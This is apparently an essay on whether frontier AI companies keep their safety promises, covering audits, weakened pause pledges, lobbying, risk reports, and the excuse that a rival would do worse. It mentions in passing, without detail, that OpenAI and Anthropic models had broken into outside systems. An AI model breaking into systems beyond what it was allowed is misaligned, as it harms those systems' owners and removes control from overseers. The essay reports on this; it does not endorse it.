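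## Checking promises against conduct

Frontier developers have already made some promises of this kind in their safety frameworks, and their leaders have made others to governments, customers and staff. An assessor can check a promise without knowing why anyone made it. The check has five steps:

1. Quote the promise exactly and give its date, because paraphrases often make a promise sound firmer or softer than it was.
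2. Note who could verify it. Anyone can see whether a document has appeared, but only insiders can see how a company divides its computing power.
3. Find the first occasion when keeping the promise was expensive.
4. Record what the company did on that occasion.
5. Record whether the company announced any change beforehand, afterwards or not at all.

xAI provides a simple example. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, which anyone could verify. The cost of keeping the promise was some staff time while the company was preparing a new model, Grok 4. TechCrunch reported that the deadline passed in May without any acknowledgement from xAI. The company published the framework in August, about six weeks after it released Grok 4.

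That was a broken promise, though a small one. It was definite and still in force when xAI missed the deadline. A company is justified in revising a promise if it announces the change before the promise becomes hard to keep and gives a good reason that it couldn't have foreseen when it made the promise. Notice alone isn't enough, since a company can announce in advance that it is dropping a promise merely because keeping it would be too burdensome. Other promises are too vague to break. In 2023 several companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do so.

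### Scoring companies on what they publish

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments covered testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated audio and images, reporting what models can and can't do, studying risks to society, and using AI on major social problems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

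The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself, so leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the company scores it describes.

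These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept every promise in secret would do badly, even though only one of the commitments was about reporting to the public. A company could also earn points without doing much. Several got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produced either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research even though it dissolved its best-known safety team during the period assessed.

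EleutherAI, a research group that builds openly released models, had criticised the transparency index on which Wang and colleagues based their method. It argued that the index gave too much weight to things companies can fix on paper "without making real change". EleutherAI was not a neutral critic, because it also thought the index was biased against open models like its own, but the first objection applies equally to the White House audit.

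The audit can't show that signing changed anyone's behaviour either. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 group about 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Seven reviewers graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table adds scores reported by eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MITSMR Middle East.

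| Company | White House audit (evidence to December 2024) | Safety Index (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | First of nine, 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Second, 2.28 (C) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | Third, 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 66.7% | Fourth |
| xAI | Did not sign | Seventh, 0.65 (F) |

xAI has no audit score because it made no promise to the White House. An assessor who counted only broken promises would therefore favour companies that promised little, and the index partly corrects for that.

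The index has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it isn't a neutral examiner. It doesn't seem to have favoured its supporters, though. Musk signed that letter and gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his company received a failing grade. A more serious problem is that the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the disagreement among reviewers. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. Evidence collection ended on June 3, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems.

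Both scores are useful for finding gaps in a company's record, but an assessor still has to look at a particular promise to find out whether the company kept it.

### Promises that the companies changed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Leike led the new team. Outsiders couldn't verify how much computing power it received. In May 2024, after both men had resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

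OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. That is a reason to close the team, but not to refuse it chips. The promise's wording might be a better defence, because "secured to date" fixed the total at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power later grew fivefold, 20% of the old total would be only 4% of the new one. The promise also didn't say how much the team should get each year. But OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power the work had received across the company. On the available evidence, it probably broke the promise.

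In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements after a risky release by a rival. This case is different because OpenAI announced the exception in advance. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's reason for the exception is that holding back alone has limited value.

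OpenAI wouldn't break a promise by using the clause under those conditions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Safety Index panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the clause's wording, though OpenAI would be the one judging most of the conditions. Outsiders could check only whether it had announced the change and, perhaps, whether its safeguards were still stronger than the rival's.

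Anthropic made a firmer promise and later withdrew it. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The policy required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In an October 2024 version, Anthropic warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3, published in February 2026, replaced the commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise of regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work.

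Anthropic's reasons were that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

The difficulty of interpreting tests is a fair reason to revise the pledge, because nobody knew in 2023 how ambiguous the results would be. Competition is a weaker reason, because rivals were already racing in 2023 and a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would let them get ahead. The revision was therefore only partly justified, but Anthropic announced it rather than secretly breaking the pledge.

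The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause. Its reviewers say that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such promises, and that some of the four companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that companies began weakening their promises before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

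In June 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for technologies mainly intended to injure people. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the required government certifications, so it may not have won the contract even without the pledge. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. To explain the decision, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead its development.

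The spread of AI and the worsening international situation were real changes that could justify allowing some military work. They don't obviously justify removing the whole prohibition, since Google could have kept a narrower one, as Anthropic did on fully autonomous weapons. Google gave its reasons when it published the new principles, so employees and customers had little chance to object beforehand.

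Meta's best-known promise was Zuckerberg's July 2024 written commitment to open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Three months earlier he had told an interviewer that Meta would stop releasing models this way if their capabilities changed enough to make doing so irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights and said it hoped to open later versions. Because Zuckerberg had stated an exception at the start without defining it, the promise was nearly impossible to break. A critic could still fairly ask which danger made Muse Spark unsuitable for open release, or whether the reason was commercial.

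Meta published a safety framework by the deadline that it and 15 other companies had accepted at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Safety Index credits Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks, but faults it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that undermines its whistleblowing policy.

xAI's later record is worse. The index reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about release. If they are right, the framework that xAI eventually published can't easily be broken, because crossing a threshold doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Musk has answered criticism of this sort by saying that safety is everyone's job and not the task of a separate department. That might describe a good engineering culture, but an outsider can't check it without knowing who may stop a release.

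### What the companies ask of legislators

A leader can keep his own promises and still work against laws that would make every company keep them. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI developers should face independent audits, under a federal agency that would license the most powerful models. The following year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

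A company can oppose a state law and still support a federal one, so OpenAI's requests to Congress are the better test. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". That reversed his position on licensing but not on audits, since an auditor can report on a company without having the power to stop it. OpenAI's position on audits will soon be easier to judge. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

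Anthropic has supported more state regulation than OpenAI has. Amodei wrote that the company helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (August 2026) reported that he had endorsed a central regulator similar to FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

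In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with several congressional offices leaked to the press. The bill would have overridden a significant part of state law and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company's response and Mowshowitz's objections to it.

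Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft turned the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it would eventually like. He said the bill let states keep laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited state regulation. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The original wording seems to have gone further in limiting states than Anthropic's public position did, and the company promised to correct it only after the leak.

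The dispute over blocking models is harder to settle. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it in court later, because some AI disasters can't be undone. They disagree about whether a wrongful ban is worse than a late one. A company that sells models has a financial reason to fear a wrongful ban more, but a company worried about abuse of government power could hold the same view, especially after the Pentagon blacklisted it.

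By December, three serious federal bills on frontier AI were before Congress, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Anthropic's compromise looks less necessary now than it may have in September, before the midterm elections changed control of Congress.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, included the leaked draft in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. He also listed the weakened scaling policy and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later backed away from that letter. Calvin also objected that the company had written a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker than its main policy and which had no binding rules for models used only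 inside the company. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own published rules gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to follow.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to Calvin. Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples "were mistakes by Anthropic", but disagreed with the thrust of the criticism. He said much of it concerned the consequences of a strategy Anthropic had followed for years, which he calls the race to the top: the company can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by staying at the frontier and building AI responsibly. He also listed actions he called "very costly to us commercially", including support for California's transparency law and strong safeguards against biological weapons. Amodei said these "far outweigh" Calvin's list, and that he is proud of the company's track record and stands by it.

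Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also defended the changes to the scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

Amodei's list is relevant to his motives, but support for a California law can't show whether Anthropic kept a promise to pause. One item on the list also needs qualifying, because *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters were off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed this itself and downgraded its own earlier assessment, which counts in favour of its honesty. To decide whether the lapse broke a promise, an assessor would have to check whether the safeguards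 Anthropic had promised for its products also covered paid contractors.

The evidence for a race to the top is also mixed. After Anthropic published its framework in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their own. But these four companies had also made promises at the Seoul summit, and the Future of Life Institute links their recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. They may have been copying Anthropic, responding to governments, or both. Four companies, including Anthropic, later weakened their promises to pause, so companies may copy a leading company's retreat as easily as its good practices.

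### Companies' reports on their own models

The question of who can verify a promise also arises when a company reports on itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters because Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for such acceleration. The company had revised that threshold since its previous report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

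METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

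METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, and METR did not show that it was false. But the statement left out the most important uncertainty, since a small error in the estimate could put the company past the threshold.

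Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Because the threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, an assessor should ask what Anthropic expected in August as well as what it had measured.

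METR's broader study doesn't settle that question, because it covered October. Most of the team thought Anthropic was then improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

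Outsiders can't fully check either side. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. Anthropic's reason is plausible, though a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could give the same one. But Anthropic gave METR the private report that made the comparison possible and allowed it to publish an unfavourable conclusion. A rival that shared nothing would have avoided this criticism without being more candid.

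In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report on the same subject that the risk was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR relied partly on later evidence to reach its own conclusion. Because a company can reach a correct conclusion on inadequate evidence, an assessor should check its reasoning even when its models have caused no harm.

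Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on November 29, according to The News International, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the unit's recent gains.

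Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing newer work, or may have meant that AI was contributing a lot to progress that hadn't yet sped up overall. But the audiences also differed. A low figure reassures people worried about safety, while a story about AI improving itself may impress customers and investors. Google DeepMind could clear this up by updating the capability index it used in October and estimating how much of any change came from AI.

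## Testing the defence that someone worse would do it

Jared Kaplan defended ending Anthropic's pledge to pause by saying stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. This is a form of the replacement excuse, the defence that refusing would change nothing because someone else would do the same or worse. Leaders relied on similar reasoning when they founded OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

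The defence is much older than AI. The economists Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested it in experiments and collected examples from other fields. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would take its place and care less about humanitarian law. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who went to prison for helping to hide its losses, said the company would have found another finance chief, but added that this didn't excuse him any more than it would excuse a murderer.

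A leader who uses this defence for building powerful AI relies on three premises: that someone will build it anyway, that his company is safer than its likely replacement, and that taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gain in safety.

Even if a rival would eventually have built the same technology, a leader who builds it five years sooner gives the world five fewer years to prepare. The likely replacement also depends on whether the leader would resign or close the company. If Altman resigned, OpenAI's board would appoint a successor, so he should be compared with that person. If Anthropic closed, its staff, customers and computing power would go to several rivals. Anthropic scores only slightly higher than OpenAI on the Safety Index but far higher than xAI, so much would depend on which rival gained most. Because xAI scores so low, Musk would find it hard to argue that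 whoever took its place would be worse.

### When entering the race lowers the risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads the race and 20% if a careless one does. Without a newcomer, there is a 30% chance that a careful company will lead, so the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%, or 17%. If a careful newcomer raises that chance to 60%, the total risk falls to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%.

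Entry therefore helps only if the extra speed it brings adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk. Speed could add risk by leaving less time for safety research or by frightening rivals into cutting tests short. These numbers are invented to illustrate what a founder has to estimate and how easily added risk can cancel the gain. In the table, the newcomer always has a 30% chance of leading.

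| Assumption | Risk without the newcomer | Risk with the newcomer, ignoring speed | Added risk that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer is as careful as it believes | 17% | 14% | 3 points |
| Its true risk is 15%, not 10% | 17% | 15.5% | 1.5 points |
| It takes half its chance of leading from another careful company | 17% | 15.5% | 1.5 points |
| Both of these problems apply | 17% | 17% | None |

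Founders are likely to make both mistakes. People tend to judge their own side generously, as the students in the motorcycle case did. And a company that attracts safety-minded researchers will probably take many of them from its most careful rivals. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Leike later.

The calculation also goes wrong when several founders make it separately. Suppose three newcomers each expect to take 30 points of the chance of leading from careless companies, which would lower the risk by 3 points, and each adds 2 points of risk through speed. Each founder expects to lower the risk by 1 point overall, so together they expect to lower it by 3. But careless companies had only 70 points to lose, so taking their place can lower the risk by at most 7 points, while the added speed raises it by 6. Together, the three newcomers can lower the risk by 1 point at most.

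Deciding whether to continue a company is different from deciding whether to start it. Closing Anthropic now wouldn't undo whatever speed it added to the race by entering. That effect matters for judging the founders' choice to start the company, but whether to train the next model depends on what that model would add. A leader could be right to continue with a company he should never have started, or wrong to continue with one he was right to start.

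### Glover and the philosophers who answered him

The best-known philosophical treatment of the excuse is Jonathan Glover's essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Glover observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument seriously in troubling cases, but that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to answer. He treated it as one of several arguments that a single person's act is too insignificant to matter.

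In one of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. Later the bandits begin to feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a developer can't dismiss its contribution to the pressure on its rivals just because the contribution is small.

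This principle doesn't answer the replacement excuse, however. If another bandit is waiting to take each bean that one bandit leaves, the villagers gain nothing from his restraint. Glover therefore also considered indirect effects. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, describes what he called spirals, in which an act that seems to make no difference makes one through what it leads to. For example, a new AI company might provoke a rival to spend more or encourage someone to found another. Refusals can have such effects too. Glover thought acts of moral independence make it easier for others to resist social pressure.

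Fairness gives another possible reason to refuse. Glover distinguished someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others work harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. But according to the course notes, a person who cares about fairness may object to both, because failing to do one's part can be unfair even if nobody else has to do more. A developer that keeps training while its rivals hold back would be unfair in either sense if holding back lost them customers.

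Bernard Williams had made a more basic objection to consequentialism two years earlier. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but is offered a job researching it. If George refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought that this ignored George's integrity, meaning his relation to the projects and convictions that make his life his own. Glover discussed the argument as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies might rule the world, but not with his help.

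George is less like Amodei than like a safety researcher who takes a job at a company she distrusts. George thinks nobody should do the work, whereas Amodei thinks it could bring enormous benefits and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. Amodei's integrity depends mainly on whether he would follow through on that.

Kagan (2011) considers cases where many people together cause harm but no single act seems to matter. He argues that some act must trigger the harm, and since nobody knows whose, each person should multiply the chance that theirs will by the harm that would follow. A leader who is 95% sure that a rival would replace him therefore still has to count the 5% chance that no one would. If the replacement would make the outcome worse, as with George's rival, that counts in favour of staying.

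### Experiments on the excuse

Falk and colleagues tested how people behave when their refusal probably won't matter. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and offered each of them €10 for agreeing to the death of a healthy mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the 124 who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without knowing what the others had chosen. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. In these groups 58.6% took it, and no mice survived. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research but couldn't use them, and would otherwise have killed them all. Participants learned this afterwards.)

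A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or let the charity have €15. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where the charity received €120 only if everyone refused the money, 58.3% kept it. When the groups repeated the choice after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

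At least two people in each of the 15 groups kept the money. Each of the 120 participants could therefore truthfully say that refusing alone would have changed nothing, yet together they cost the charity €1,800. The excuse that someone else would do it anyway can be accurate and still contribute to the harm, because each person who relies on it makes it true for everyone else. The same could happen among frontier AI developers, since each leader who keeps building because his rivals will is also one of the rivals the other leaders are responding to.

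The order of decisions mattered as well. When another 240 people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% kept the money in the first round. About 95% of those who knew that the donation was already lost kept it, compared with about 32% of those who could still save the donation. Falk and colleagues also found that in both group experiments where people chose simultaneously, nearly 18% of those who believed that their choice couldn't matter refused the money anyway.

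Competition can make the effect much stronger. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only once, someone who refused could reduce the number of trades, and 16% of participants tried to trade for tiny gains. When anyone could serve the whole market, others could easily replace someone who refused, and 83% tried to trade for tiny gains.

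Trade was just as heavy in groups made up only of people with near-average scruples, so the least scrupulous traders weren't solely responsible for it. In further sessions, the researchers told some traders that many people had been active in an earlier market and told others that few had. Those who expected more competitors traded more themselves. A chief executive who tells his staff that rivals will never slow down may therefore make his own company less likely to slow down, whether or not he is right.

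Researchers disagree about how well social norms restrain people who have this excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) cautiously concluded from a series of experiments that a clear norm of moral conduct can limit the excuse's effect. Ziegler and colleagues describe that result more strongly, saying that participants did not use the excuse where the norm was to see the selfish act as immoral. But in Ziegler and colleagues' own study, 841 of 1,022 participants said it was socially inappropriate for a person deciding alone to take €1 instead of giving UNICEF €1.50. Traders disapproved of trading about equally in every type of market, and still traded most where others could replace them.

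A preliminary study of 2,414 Germans suggests that just hearing the excuse can weaken a norm. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked people to make choices such as whether to take a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey with lower emissions. Some also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. People who read such statements made more selfish choices, particularly about travel and clothing, and thought selfish choices were more common.

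None of these participants could claim that they would do less harm than someone else, because a mouse died in the same way whoever took the €10. The experiments therefore test the belief that harm will happen anyway, not the belief that a careful company would do less of it. They do suggest where norms might help. Most people agree that an executive shouldn't lie to a safety board, but fewer agree that he shouldn't train a more powerful model, and investors and customers usually reward him for training one.

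### Whether a careful company improves its rivals

Amodei's defence of Anthropic is broader than the claim that someone worse would take its place, because the race to the top is also meant to make rivals safer. In the calculation above, suppose the careless companies copied enough of the newcomer's practices to lower their own risk from 20% to 15%. Total risk would fall to 12%, and entry would help as long as the extra speed added less than 5 percentage points of risk, compared with 3 if they copied nothing.

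Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this is supposed to work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a practice, X, Amodei asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

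This is plausible, since the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is reporting his own experience, and outsiders can't check his account because he describes the practice only as X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite X even if it didn't decide their choice. Rivals might then get a false impression of what recruits want.

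Promises to governments explain some of the apparent copying. Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025, after promising to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. But OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit, so neither was keeping a promise made there. Both may have been following Anthropic, whose framework came first, though Google DeepMind may also have been preparing for the summit. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access, are a more recent example of possible copying. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. The companies and the White House then signed an accord that, by Amodei's account, advocated similar steps across the industry. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators. OpenAI may have been following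 Anthropic, the accord or both, and Anthropic's proposal may have influenced the accord.

It would be better evidence if a rival copied a practice that required large sacrifices, because a company can publish a document to help its reputation without changing how it builds models. Rivals' recruiters could also say which reasons candidates gave for turning them down, and whether their companies changed anything as a result.

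Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz uses these points to argue that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that it could encourage better safety practices from second place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate, in which case copying them would not make anyone safe enough.

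Some critics say the acceleration began before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and several of his future co-founders worked on those models or on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which showed that performance improves predictably with more data, computing power and model size. The journalist Karen Hao reported in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted to scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. He pressed to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3, when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

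Hao also challenges the premise that someone else would have done it anyway. She found that no other company, including Google, spent without restraint on scaling until ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. If she is right, Amodei and his colleagues probably brought today's race forward, though we can only guess by how much. Google had already invented the Transformer, the design GPT models use, and its researchers were training their own large language models. DeepMind moved more resources into the field after GPT-3.

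Amodei again replies that Anthropic has made sacrifices for its mission. *TIME* has reported, for example, that Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. This is good evidence that Amodei took the danger of acceleration seriously, and also that one company's restraint may achieve little. But his critics can cite the same episode, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on models descended from ones Amodei had helped to scale up.

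### Why the leaders do not simply agree to stop

The defence that someone worse would do it is less convincing here than it would be if the replacements were strangers, because they are a handful of people who know one another. In *An easy coordination problem* (April 2026), the AI researcher Katja Grace asked why the four leaders who warn of catastrophe (Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei) don't just agree to pause. She noted that they are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances. She doubted that they were bringing "their A game" to the problem.

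Her readers offered several answers. One was that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis hold power that investors or a parent company gave them and might take back if progress stopped. This explains Hassabis's position best and Musk's least, though even Musk needs capital from people who expect growth. Another reader thought that chief executives have less control over their companies than they like people to think. But staff might not be the obstacle, since Fortune reported that senior executives were among the employees who signed the July 2026 petition for government help with pacing.

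Rivalry between the leaders is a less flattering explanation. A reader's comment on *An easy coordination problem* suggested that two companies might each prefer a 49% chance of taking over the world, with a 2% chance that it is destroyed, to a guaranteed half. If a leader counts losing and destruction as equally worthless, he should take that gamble only if he values complete control more than about twice as much as half of it. Few people would admit to that preference, but a leader who thought his rival would misuse the other half might hold it. The leaders also have reasons to distrust one another's promises, and another reader cited the deal Musk had already made with Altman.

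American antitrust law is a more concrete obstacle. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay new products could look like one. A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that the ban protected public safety. But competitors may generally lobby the government together, and the Justice Department has a procedure for saying in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. A leader who blames antitrust law should be able to say whether his company has ever requested such a review.

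*Coordinated Pausing* describes what such an agreement might contain. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work while researchers studied the danger and put safeguards in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law. The paper treats antitrust as one of the main obstacles, particularly when the companies make the agreement themselves. If a law required the pause, they would not need an agreement.

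They would still have to know that everyone was complying. A company can see whether a rival has released a model, but not whether it is training one or using a stronger model internally. Very large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide, but a small team looking for a more efficient training method would be almost impossible to detect. A shared auditor could help, but only if each company showed the auditor work it keeps secret from the others. Without such checks, a sincere leader might refuse to pause because he expected a less sincere one to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the result, with developers increasingly accepting that they might need to slow down but unable to do so alone without losing ground to rivals.

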